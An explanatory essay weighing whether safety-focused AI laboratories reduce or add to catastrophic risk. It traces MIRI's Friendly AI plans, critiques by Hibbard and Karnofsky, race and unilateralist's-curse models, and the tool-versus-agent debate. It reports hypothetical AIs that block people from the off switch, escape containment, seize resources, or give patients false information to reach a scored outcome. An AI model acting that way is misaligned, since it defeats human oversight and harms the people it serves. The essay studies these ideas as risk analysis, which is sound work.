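# Do safety-focused AI developers reduce the risk from advanced AI or add to it?

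## What was Friendly AI, and why did outsiders set out to build it?

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an advanced AI designed so that its goals stay beneficial to people, even as it improves itself. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the institute's 2011 strategic plan. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013, according to the EA Forum's reference page. The institute was a small charity, independent of the companies, universities and military agencies that led AI research, but it planned to build a superhuman AI itself, or at least to work out how someone else could do so safely.

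Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) starts from humans' own very general ability to solve problems in unrelated domains. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which an AI good enough at AI research improves its own design, becomes better at making further improvements, and eventually far exceeds human ability. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion that takes weeks or hours. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and the research field that works on it. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, while safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm at a given level of capability. People disagree about whether anyone can do much safety research without also doing capability research.

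"Friendly" describes an AI's behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction on Ray Kurzweil's website, defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humans and humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined the opposite as "an AI that starts killing people". Such an AI need not hate anyone. In a stock example he discussed, people ask an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then an unsolved problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do so, killing everyone who lives there.

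### The argument, step by step

The Institute never published its case in exactly this form, but its documents and conversations up to 2013 support the following reconstruction.

1. AGI is coming. Computers keep getting faster, faster computers lower the skill needed to build an AGI, and no ban would hold everywhere.
2. Most of the goals an AGI could have would be fatal to people. High intelligence can go with almost any goal, and almost any goal gives a powerful system reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown.
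3. The first AGI may decide the outcome, because an intelligence explosion could put it beyond correction before any other system catches up.
4. Nobody yet knows how to give such a system stable, beneficial goals, and hardly anyone is trying to find out.
5. So someone careful should build the first AGI, or should supply the theory to whoever does.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of an October 2013 meeting, discusses the second premise at length. Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, spoke with three critics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. One of Yudkowsky's examples was an AI whose only goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible. Shutdown would mean a shorter stack, so the AI has a reason to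 block people from reaching the off switch, even though nobody programmed it to be hostile.

Amodei accepted that it was logically possible for an AI to have a goal as pointless as making paperclips. But he and Steinhardt doubted that real engineering would produce such an AI, since a system that confused smiles with happiness would probably fail at many other things before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that a system can detect and correct a false belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but a wrong value produces no such signal, so an AI could become extremely competent while still pursuing the wrong goal. His argument seems the better of the two, but it leaves open how often ordinary development would produce a badly wrong value.

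Yudkowsky had two reasons for the third premise. He thought a hard takeoff was the most likely course of events and also the conservative assumption, much as a bridge engineer plans for ten times the expected traffic. A design that stays Friendly through a leap to superintelligence should also survive a slow climb. Assuming a hard takeoff is good practice when designing a machine, because a team that overbuilds its safeguards loses little if takeoff turns out to be slow. The assumption is much less suitable for choosing a strategy, because a team that hurries in the expectation that the first AGI will settle everything may have added to the danger needlessly.

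The fourth premise explains why the Institute focused on technical problems. According to MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), its main concern was that no one knew how to create a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences. Keeping AI away from "bad" people was a much smaller concern, because good people would fail too.

### The design of 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky envisioned a system that would begin as a seed AI, a program built to redesign itself. He divided the work of making it Friendly into content (getting particular decisions right), acquisition (being able to learn what is right) and structure (wanting to learn it). Structure mattered most to him because he thought the programmers would almost certainly make mistakes. A fixed list of prohibitions would preserve those mistakes, but an AI that regarded its goals as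 a fallible attempt at something better could look for them and fix them.

One proposed safeguard, for example, is a counter that tracks how many improvements a young AI makes to itself while its programmers are away. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the AI's goal system treats further growth as highly desirable (+1,000) until the counter reaches 50,000. Growth then becomes slightly undesirable (−100), and the AI sends for the programmers. At 51,000 it becomes strongly undesirable (−10,000), and the AI suspends itself until they arrive. The AI has to agree with the reason for the rule, because it can rewrite itself and could remove a rule it saw as an obstacle.

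Yudkowsky then limited the safeguard by requiring any such slowdown to be short compared with the gaps between rival projects. Otherwise, a team with no interest in Friendliness would overtake. Competition was therefore already reducing the time for checking in the 2001 plan.

Success would produce what he called the Transition Guide, an intelligence well above the human level that would safely develop nanotechnology and other powerful technologies and guide humanity through the change. He expected it to become a "Sysop", a sort of operating system for all the matter in human space, under which nobody could kill, harm or alter another person without permission. He thought this would follow from Friendliness and the facts, not from a decision by the programmers. The main fact was that creating many independent superintelligences would be like turning over cards from a deck, with an aggressor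 turning up sooner or later. In this comparison, every independent AI is another card, even if its makers meant well.

### Talent instead of law

Yudkowsky expected government regulation to make matters worse. Every mandatory feature he had heard proposed was supposed to be unbreakable or impossible to remove, which he considered the wrong way to think about a mind that rewrites itself. He predicted that legislators would choose whichever rules sounded most reassuring. He thought even a correct theory would be hard to enforce, and compared the attempt to a law requiring programmers to write modular code. Someone who didn't understand modularity would write code that only looked modular, and a court couldn't reliably tell the difference.

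Yudkowsky thought a ban would be worse than regulation. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in 2000 that "we" should relinquish the most dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" existed. Under a ban, he argued, computing power would keep growing and the lead would pass to whichever states or factions ignored it. He also thought fear distorted the choice. A plan with a supposed 5% chance of avoiding danger entirely, and a 90% risk of disaster otherwise, can feel better than a plan that accepts a 20% risk outright, even though the first plan's total risk is 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90). His arithmetic is right, but for AI the argument depends on the 20%, the risk that remains when careful people build AI, and nobody had a way to measure that risk.

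He relied on researchers' talent rather than on law. He expected faster computers to slowly lower the intelligence needed to create AI until the best research project could do it. But he thought faster computers would not lower the intelligence needed to devise a theory of Friendliness. Early on, any group brilliant enough to build an AI would probably be brilliant enough to make it Friendly, but later, mediocre groups could build one without understanding it. He thought a government review board would help only if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board.

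It follows that the best time to create a Friendly AI is soon after the hardware allows it, so the argument for safety was also a reason to hurry. The number of competitors also matters. If computing power became so plentiful that crude methods such as artificial evolution worked as well as careful design, any project that skipped Friendliness would win, and Yudkowsky thought humanity might survive with ten first-rank projects "but not a hundred".

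He also expected safety to add little work. He guessed that a project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careful team would be only slightly slower than a careless one.

### Hibbard's objection: who will own the machines?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought all this left out politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) agreed that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas and that many of them would want their AI to serve everyone. But he argued that this would make little difference, because wealthy organisations would get the ideas by reading them, hiring the researchers, buying the work or, in the case of governments, seizing it. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers rather than the five-thousand-dollar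 ones on researchers' desks, and their owners would choose the values. A corporation would choose profit, and a government would choose political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force them to choose differently, through regulation and an agency to monitor development, much as the law restrains the makers of cars and household chemicals.

He supported the same point with a technical complaint that the Institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, so any organisation could define them to suit itself.

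Hibbard was the better forecaster of who would own AI. The strongest AI systems of 2026 belong to a handful of very rich companies, and the researchers who work on them do not make the final decisions. His case for regulation is less complete. He drafted an enforceable rule when the Institute asked for one, but a regulator who demands good values needs some way to tell whether a system has them, and the Institute said nobody could do that. The two positions are compatible. Perhaps no one knows how to give an AI good values, and once someone learns how, the owners may decide whose values it gets.

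Two years later, Hibbard (2005) criticised Yudkowsky's newer plan in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. Yudkowsky had by then proposed that an AI should work out what humanity collectively would want and act on that, and he still advised people against fighting over the design. Hibbard thought this implied that the Institute must develop AI before any other group, and he found it hard to imagine the Institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. If it did, he expected the US government to take over the project. He cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, was threatened with prison if he continued or publicised the work. Hibbard also argued that if Yudkowsky's process failed to find a collective will, and so did not create a superintelligence,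 someone else could still create one by other means.

### How insiders described the mission

By 2011 even people who doubted the Institute seldom opposed its goal. In an exchange that Open Philanthropy (2011) posted, a sceptic told the Institute that a Friendly AI would be "astronomically beneficial" if someone could create it before an unfriendly one, but did not believe that the Institute's work would help bring it about.

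A few months later Karnofsky, who would publish a long critique of the Institute in 2012, put similar doubts to Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported its work. In their published phone call and emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn gave a double-digit percentage as the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster", and at least 10% as the chance of AGI arriving within two decades. He compared the situation to having a terminal illness, when it makes no sense to wait for better research conditions, and to defusing a bomb. Amodei, who was also on the call and went on to run a safety-focused AI developer, questioned the bomb comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what they expected, and perhaps "the actions we associate with defusing the bomb" were the most likely to set it off. He gave no example, but it is hard to find an earlier or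 shorter statement of the worry that safety-focused developers add to the risk.

Tallinn said the Institute's most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem. He also wanted it to develop tools, such as hidden tripwires that would shut an AGI down if its behaviour strayed from expected norms. He thought the world needed many more safety-conscious groups, commercial or not, than the two to five he knew of. He hoped the Institute's work would make it more likely that a Friendly AI would come first, and that any other AGI would have safety-aware developers.

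At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, "so our mission: just go do it". He no longer relied on the leading projects to be careful, because they showed far less concern than he thought necessary. He had also abandoned the 2001 estimate that being careful would take almost no extra effort. He now expected about a tenth of the work to go into specifying the AI's goals, and the other nine-tenths into building the rest to an unusually rigorous standard, so that the goals survived self-improvement. Muehlhauser added that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine-learning methods, with an architecture quite unlike one built for safety from the ground up. If so, a careful team would start well behind. Much of the reason to expect that a small careful group could win had depended on the 2001 estimate, and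 no longer held.

There was also some doubt about what kind of AI to prepare for. Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks were still around but had lost, and Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Today's leading systems are neural networks produced by automated training with enormous computing power. This is closer to the case Yudkowsky feared in 2001, where brute computation replaces understanding, than to the one he planned for.

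He did not insist that MIRI be the one to succeed. He said that if the US National Security Agency turned out to have a Friendly AI project far ahead of MIRI's, he would simply have been wrong to think nobody was working on it.

### Building, designing, warning

The 2001 plan combined three activities that have quite different effects. The Institute had launched its own Friendly AI project, was trying to persuade other projects to adopt Friendly AI, and was spreading the theory as widely as it could. Yudkowsky called this approach "selective support", meaning choosing a preferred technology and speeding up its development. MIRI has since changed course, but each activity has had successors, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

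An outsider can try to build the system, which adds another team to the race and, if it succeeds, another AGI to the world. This helps only if the team finishes first or close to it, or changes how the others behave. Muehlhauser described a common and "quite reasonable" objection, which was to ask how a nonprofit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't think in those terms, but looked at the problem and tried to pull resources towards it. That is an honest description of his motive, but it doesn't answer the objection.

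An outsider can instead design a safe system, or parts of one, for others to use. The designer doesn't have to build advanced AI before anyone else, but someone has to be willing to use the design. Yudkowsky had never been very hopeful about approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its AI safe, because he thought safety had to be part of the design from the start. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety work people did beforehand, the later in development a project could add safety, whereas building it in from the start would take less technical work but far more persuasion.

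The theory also has to be specific enough to follow. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2012) warned designers against choosing the wrong target for an AI and against assuming that a system will work in untested conditions. In a commentary printed with the chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen found little wrong with the advice but compared it to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high". More specific advice, however, carries a risk. Muehlhauser raised the possibility that people would use knowledge about Friendly AI to build ordinary AGI, and asked how much of its work MIRI could safely do in public. Yudkowsky said he would be keener on building an open research field if he could picture everyone knowing how to make a Friendly AI when nobody had known how to make an AGI five years earlier.

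An outsider can instead study the problem and warn people about it, without building anything. This adds no competitor and reveals the least about how to build AI. According to Tallinn, it was also how the Institute had done the most good. But it depends on other people acting on the warning, and a warning that AGI would give its maker nearly unlimited power may also make the people it was meant to caution want to build it.

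Supporters of safety-focused developers argue that advanced AI will be built whether or not cautious people take part, so if they stay out, only careless people will build it. Critics argue that each such project contributes to the danger it is meant to prevent, because it adds another competitor, source of dangerous knowledge and chance of failure.

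## Does one more well-meaning project add to the risk?

The simplest objection to a new safety-focused AI project is that it adds one more AI project to the world. This objection came up in October 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had helped start that year. In *How to get that Friendly Singularity* (the Singularity is the arrival of superhuman intelligence), Mitchell Porter (2009) tried to set out Yudkowsky's plan as a research programme. In Porter's version, researchers build an AI whose first goal is to work out what human beings value, with safeguards to stop it killing anyone in the process. The AI then changes itself to pursue those values. Porter had doubts, mostly about whether science understood consciousness well enough, but thought the plan definite enough to print out as "the mission statement of your personal institute for benevolent superintelligence". Two commenters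 argued over whether starting such an institute would make anyone safer.

### N projects, then N+1

One objection to a Friendly AI project is that it sets out to build the kind of AI it is meant to guard against, a general-purpose AI that improves itself without human help. One reply starts from Yudkowsky's claim that an AGI nobody has made Friendly is almost certainly fatal. If that is right and no one builds a Friendly AI, the chance of disaster is roughly the chance that someone builds an ordinary AGI. If a team switches on an AI it believes to be Friendly, the chance of disaster is the chance that the team is wrong. The attempt is therefore the worse option only if the team is more likely to fail than the rest of the world is to build an AGI. If the team has a 60% chance of failing and the rest of the world has a 90% chance of building an AGI, even a rather unreliable team looks worth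 backing.

The weak point in this argument is the word "attempt", which the commenter defined as having built and deployed the AI. A new group can choose to start a project but can't ensure that it will finish, and other groups keep working in the meantime. The critic replied that if the world has N projects, each of which might "almost-succeed" and so endanger human survival, a new group that pursues fast, general-purpose power makes N+1, and "our best intentions might not outweigh that increase". The critic preferred groups that deliberately stayed limited and built tools to make the existing AGI projects less likely to go wrong.

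The defender replied that "N+1" obscured how the newcomer's share of the danger shrinks as the number of existing projects (N) grows. In the defender's view, the newcomer's contribution to safety stays constant, or even grows if its work helps another project that wins.

This reply is right that a newcomer to a crowded field probably won't be the project that destroys the world, but the same crowding makes it unlikely to save the world by winning. The only benefit that crowding doesn't reduce is the help the newcomer gives to other projects. A group can give that help without trying to build an AGI, which is more or less what the critic wanted.

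### Where the newcomer breaks even

A little algebra makes the disagreement easier to see. Neither commenter wrote it down, and the numbers are invented for illustration. Assume that somebody will build AGI in any case and that the first one settles the outcome. Then let

- q be the newcomer's chance of being first,
- f be the chance of disaster if the newcomer is first,
- F be the chance of disaster if one of the others is first, and
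- D be the rise in F that the newcomer's presence causes.

Without the newcomer, the chance of disaster is F. With it, the chance is qf + (1 − q)(F + D). The newcomer therefore lowers the risk only if

q(F − f) > (1 − q)D.

The left side is the gain from sometimes having a more careful winner, and the right side is the damage in all other cases, where the newcomer loses but has made its rivals more dangerous.

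Suppose a newcomer has a 10% chance of being first and a 30% chance of failure if it is, while its rivals would fail 50% of the time. If the rivals don't change their behaviour in response, total risk falls from 50% to 48%. But a rise of about 2.2 percentage points in their failure rate, to 52.2%, would cancel that reduction, even though the newcomer is much safer than they are. Each point of change in the rivals' failure rate matters nine times as much as a point of change in the newcomer's, because they are nine times as likely to be first.

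D could rise because rivals cut their testing to stay ahead, and researchers use models of AI races to study when that would happen. It could also rise because rivals learn something from the newcomer that makes their systems more powerful but no safer. D can also be negative. If a group has no chance of winning but its work lowers everyone else's failure rate from 50% to 49%, it does half as much good as the contender in the example does in the best case.

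Nobody knows F or f to within 20 percentage points or can observe D directly, so the formula can't be used to decide whether to found a laboratory. It does show that expecting to be more careful than the other developers isn't reason enough to found one. A founder also needs a decent chance of winning and some reason to think the others won't get worse.

### Who loses when the newcomer wins

In the calculation so far, the newcomer takes its 10% chance of winning evenly from everyone else. In practice, most of it may come from one kind of rival. If G is the failure rate of the projects that would otherwise have won, the gain becomes q(G − f). If the newcomer displaces careless projects that fail 70% of the time, total risk falls from 50% to 46%, and the others' failure rate would have to rise by 4.4 points to cancel that. If it displaces a careful project that fails only 20% of the time, total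 risk rises to 51% even before anyone reacts.

A new safety-focused project could plausibly add to the risk. The researchers and donors who would support it are much the same people who would otherwise support the most careful of the existing projects. If they leave, that project becomes less likely to win, and it may also become less careful without the people who used to object. A newcomer that recruits from careless projects does better on both counts, as long as it doesn't hire the people who were restraining those projects.

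### If the first AGI doesn't settle it

The critic in the 2009 exchange instead saw every project that nearly succeeds as a separate danger. Suppose that each of ten projects independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. If a more careful eleventh project joins them with a 1% chance, the total rises to 19.1%. On this view, a newcomer can't reduce the total risk just by being more careful than the others, because its safe system does nothing to prevent their unsafe ones.

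The extra project can still offset the risk it adds by making the others safer. If its work lowers the risk from each of the other ten from 2% to 1.9%, the total risk returns to what it was before the project joined. That seems fairly easy for a group with useful results to share. The project could also build Yudkowsky's Sysop, which would prevent everyone else's failures and so end the series of risks.

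The share shrinks here too, because in most cases another project would cause the catastrophe anyway. With 72 projects at 2% each, the total risk is already 77%, and the careful newcomer adds only about 0.2 percentage points.

Which picture fits depends on whether the first AGI decides everything. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) mention in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a few people already say AGI has arrived. If it has, being first did not end the contest, and the picture of many separate dangers fits better, at least until some system gains the power to stop the rest.

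### The unilateralist's curse

A founder has to guess at all these quantities before starting, and the people who go ahead tend to be those whose guesses were more optimistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any one of several well-meaning agents can do something that affects everyone. Each agent independently estimates whether the action would do good, and the action goes ahead if even one of them approves. The decision therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be too high.

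They named this the unilateralist's curse after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that it is the other people at the auction who would all judge the price too high.

In the model, each agent's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. When the true value is −1, so that the harm is about as large as a typical error, p is 16%.

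Suppose the action is founding an AGI project, and that doing so is harmful. One group considering it has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If four groups decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with five it is 58%, even though none of them is selfish or biased. If founding the project were instead good by the same margin, the chance that all five would wrongly decline would be about 1 in 10,000.

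One of the paper's historical cases involves reasoning that many safety-focused founders have since shared, that worse people would otherwise build a dangerous technology first. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought it likely that the Germans were working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether his decision to confide in colleagues was wrong.

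They suggest several remedies. A founder who can't consult anyone can still ask what they should believe if everyone else able to start the project had considered it and declined. In one version of their model, where good and bad ideas are equally common, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. Two agents should each require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and four should each require at least 1. Voting works better still, since a majority of the same five groups, with the same 16% error rate, would wrongly approve a project only about 3% of the time.

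However, Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among only those able to act may favour the enthusiasts, because people who thought the idea was bad never acquired the ability. This is a serious problem for AGI, because a poll of people able to found a laboratory would leave out researchers who went into other work because they thought such laboratories harmful, along with nearly everyone who would bear the risk.

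### Does the curse apply to founding a laboratory?

Bostrom and colleagues were themselves not at all sure that more deference would have made history go better. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with his access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong essay, extends this point with examples such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. According to the essay, lone actors are already held back by forces such as conformity, punishment, loss of funding and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, and a general rule of deference would slow progress further.

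This described the Singularity Institute's position in 2001 fairly well, but it poorly fits a field in which investors will pay people billions to start AI companies. The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks, because no one would be around to record an invention that killed everybody. One commenter on the essay argued that inventions can now decide humanity's fate, not merely arrive a little early. Another replied that people in every age could have said something similar.

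Another commenter observed that the result assumes everyone acts for the common good. AI founders may also want money or fame, or to be the one who did it. But dropping the assumption does little to weaken the case against them, because most of these motives make a launch look better to them than it is. Fear of losing has the same effect. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky thought that AGI researchers felt the possibility of being beaten by a rival far more keenly than that of killing everyone by their own mistake.

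A better objection is that the value of the action depends on who takes it. The model treats that value as the same for everyone, but founders of safety-focused projects think their own failure rate, f, is lower than other people's. If they have real expertise that others lack, then the people who held back were judging projects without that expertise, and their restraint is weaker evidence against the founders' project. But the founders can only estimate f, and the groups that most overrate their own carefulness are the most likely to launch. In the earlier example, if the founders believe their failure rate is 30% and it is really 50%, they contribute nothing even if nobody reacts to them.

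The model also treats the harm as happening once, as soon as anybody acts, but each new AGI project brings its own risk. When many projects already exist, one more group's restraint leaves the others in place, and the harm of joining them may be small. The curse therefore applies most strongly to the earliest founders, who could start the first project. A later founder's mistake may do less harm, but the harm from such mistakes adds up.

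Finally, real founders don't judge independently, because they read the same essays and hire from one another. If all five groups always made the same error together, the chance that someone wrongly launches would drop from 58% back to 16%, but whenever one group wrongly launched, all five would.

### Seventy-two projects in 2020, and a few leaders now

For a long time, people could only guess at N. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to list every active AGI project in the world, using publications, company databases, code repositories and suggestions from readers. They found 72, in 37 countries. A 2017 survey had found 45, but most of the increase came from better searching, since the new methods identified 70 projects that had been active in 2017. Of these, 57 were still active in 2020, so about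 13 had stopped and 15 had started in three years. Fitzgerald and colleagues regarded 72 as a lower bound because they relied on public information and searched mainly in English. They counted separately a large group of organisations that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it.

More than half of the 72 projects stated humanitarian goals, so a newcomer with good intentions was not unusual. Most were not active on safety, and some openly dismissed the concern. However, a cluster of companies, including OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, said they aimed to benefit humanity and also took some interest in safety. Many projects shared staff or parent organisations, or worked together, which is one reason to doubt that they made their decisions independently.

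If all 72 projects had been equally likely to win, a newcomer with the same chance as each of them would have reduced the risk only if its side effects were very small. The break-even value of D would have been (F − f)/N, or 0.28 of a percentage point for the failure rates used earlier, 50% and 30%. But the projects' chances were far from equal. The largest project had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest, and the four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-research projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Size was a mediocre guide to a project's chances, since neither of the Lausanne projects is among today's leading AI developers. For most of the other 68, q was close to zero, and D probably was too, because DeepMind had little reason to change its plans in response to a start-up with three employees.

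A raw count of projects would be even less informative now, because a handful of companies lead, and one of them, Anthropic, did not exist when the survey came out. With five equal rivals, the break-even value of D is 4 percentage points, compared with 0.28 in a field of 72 equals, so a serious newcomer can have larger side effects and still break even. But the resources that give a project a real chance of winning also draw its rivals' attention, so q and D probably rise together, and nobody has measured which rises faster.

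Governments' attitudes to AGI have changed as well. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government AGI projects, and only nine projects with identifiable military connections, mostly for basic research. They concluded that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. According to Rendall and colleagues, by 2024 a US commission on relations with China had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Trump has since declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. They warn that an American effort to get there first could provoke China to start racing, and could weaken safety practices and the rules that govern them.

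That is a theoretical argument about what a race would do, and it is more about countries than companies. It still matters to a founder because some of the rivals who might react are now abroad. If Americans start a laboratory because they want careful people to reach AGI first, officials in Beijing may see it as one more American attempt to get there before China.

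## Can a design meant to be friendly be more dangerous than a less ambitious one?

A careful newcomer can reduce the risk by building advanced AI first only if its AI is less likely to cause a disaster than the one somebody else would have built. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell didn't recommend the Institute. He thought that its approach, a superintelligent agent with carefully chosen goals, was far more dangerous than ordinary software that had become very intelligent. If the Institute's theory changed the risk of human extinction at all, he expected it to raise the risk, though he thought it much more likely to have no effect.

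### A proof and a hundred experts

Karnofsky imagined a scenario in which the Institute had achieved nearly everything it hoped for. It had built an AI far more intelligent than any human, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument that the AI's goals were Friendly. If the Institute then switched the AI on and let it reshape the world, Karnofsky estimated a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be about as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI.

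He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure. To illustrate his worry, he quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor known for his work in cryptography. Cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later discover that the proof or its formal definition of "security" was wrong. This still happens after decades of research. Dai expected a proof of Friendliness to be much harder to get right, without decades to refine the methods.

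A computer can check every step of a proof, but it can't check whether the definition of safety matches what people need. Extra reviewers may not help much with that either. Suppose each of 100 reviewers has a 5% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 99.4%. But if the flaw lies in an assumption they all learned from the same textbooks, 100 reviewers may be little more likely to notice it than one.

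Karnofsky thought Dai had understated the danger. The programmers might formalise their values correctly and then find that those values lead to catastrophe. Or the goals might be fine, but the AI's picture of the world might contain an error that shows up only after the AI has greatly changed its surroundings.

His main reason for pessimism was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. In an example with invented numbers, a design that must get ten independent things right, with a 79% chance of each, fails about 90% of the time. If testing finds and fixes nine in ten of the faults, the design fails only about 19% of the time. The Institute's plan allowed no such testing at the final step, because the first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it.

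### The Google Maps alternative

Karnofsky preferred tool AI, a system that only reports its conclusions, to agent AI, which acts on them. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings and try again, and the software has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

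Karnofsky thought a tool and an agent differed by a single instruction. Both calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely side effects and the other options that scored well, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever the calculation is a separate step, as he believed it was in most or all modern software. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its leading candidates with their scores instead.

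Such a tool differed from the "Oracle AI" in the Institute's writings, which Karnofsky understood as an agent trapped in a box and forced to answer questions. A tool would have no desires, so it would not want to escape. It could still misunderstand a question, but people could inspect its reasoning and use the tool to test possible goals for an agent before giving any agent power. That would supply the missing feedback, and Karnofsky thought it would probably make all earlier work on Friendliness obsolete.

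Karnofsky also answered objections he had heard in conversation. One was that a tool might need to act to gather more data. He answered that it could recommend gathering the data and explain why. He said a tool could also improve its own design for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, leaving a better tool. The most important objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky answered that a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent would be unlikely to slow down to add a theory of Friendliness. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop such people.

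He also thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant, unimportant or close to meaningless. Programmers had judged Watson's intelligence by whether it answered as a well-informed person would, so good behaviour might come as part of making AI work.

### "Just more English"

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), with contributions from Luke Muehlhauser and the researcher Carl Shulman. He thought an AI that would "just make suggestions" sounded safe only because it was described in English, while an AI's behaviour depends on its mathematics.

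Karnofsky had sketched a program that went through every possible action, predicted the outcome of each and reported the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody knew how to build the parts that would understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without examining every possible one, and explain the result. An agent needs most of the same parts, so building a safe tool would require mostly the same specialists.

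Yudkowsky thought that having the tool explain its recommendations was especially dangerous. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason for the move is a tree of billions of positions. A medical tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, even though no human can verify that the protein would fold as predicted. The designers might then require plans that people can understand, and have the program choose its explanations accordingly. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the designers reward the tool for good outcomes instead of for people's accurate understanding, it may give false information whenever that leads the patient to do what it scores as best.

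These examples are a good answer to the claim that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone. A program that selects words for their effect on the reader is acting on the world, even if its only output is text on a screen. But Google Maps doesn't select words that way, and Yudkowsky didn't show that every powerful tool must. He conceded that he hadn't made much progress in specifying what people gain when a human has to approve an AI's suggestions.

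He also disputed Karnofsky's description of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without user input, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. People notice the software that requests their input, but most code runs without it, because getting human advice takes too much time or effort or adds too little.

Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard, but thought the 90% estimate counted against the Institute only if tools offered a safer way. He doubted that they did, because even if the first six teams carefully built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world.

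The 90% failure rate, like any newcomer's, means little until somebody compares it with everyone else's. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about how often ordinary software development would end in disaster.

### What companies did with their tools

The first general-purpose chatbots were fairly close to Karnofsky's tool, since they produced text and the user decided what to do with it. Companies then connected the same kind of model to browsers, code and other software, and trained it to finish whole tasks. By 2026 the leading models worked as agents. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, had expected this. He told Fortune (2026) that agents were where companies could "make the fast buck", and called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible".

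This pattern is familiar in computer administration. At first, a new script only prints the commands it would run, and somebody reads them. Once the commands have been right for long enough, the administrator lets the script run them.

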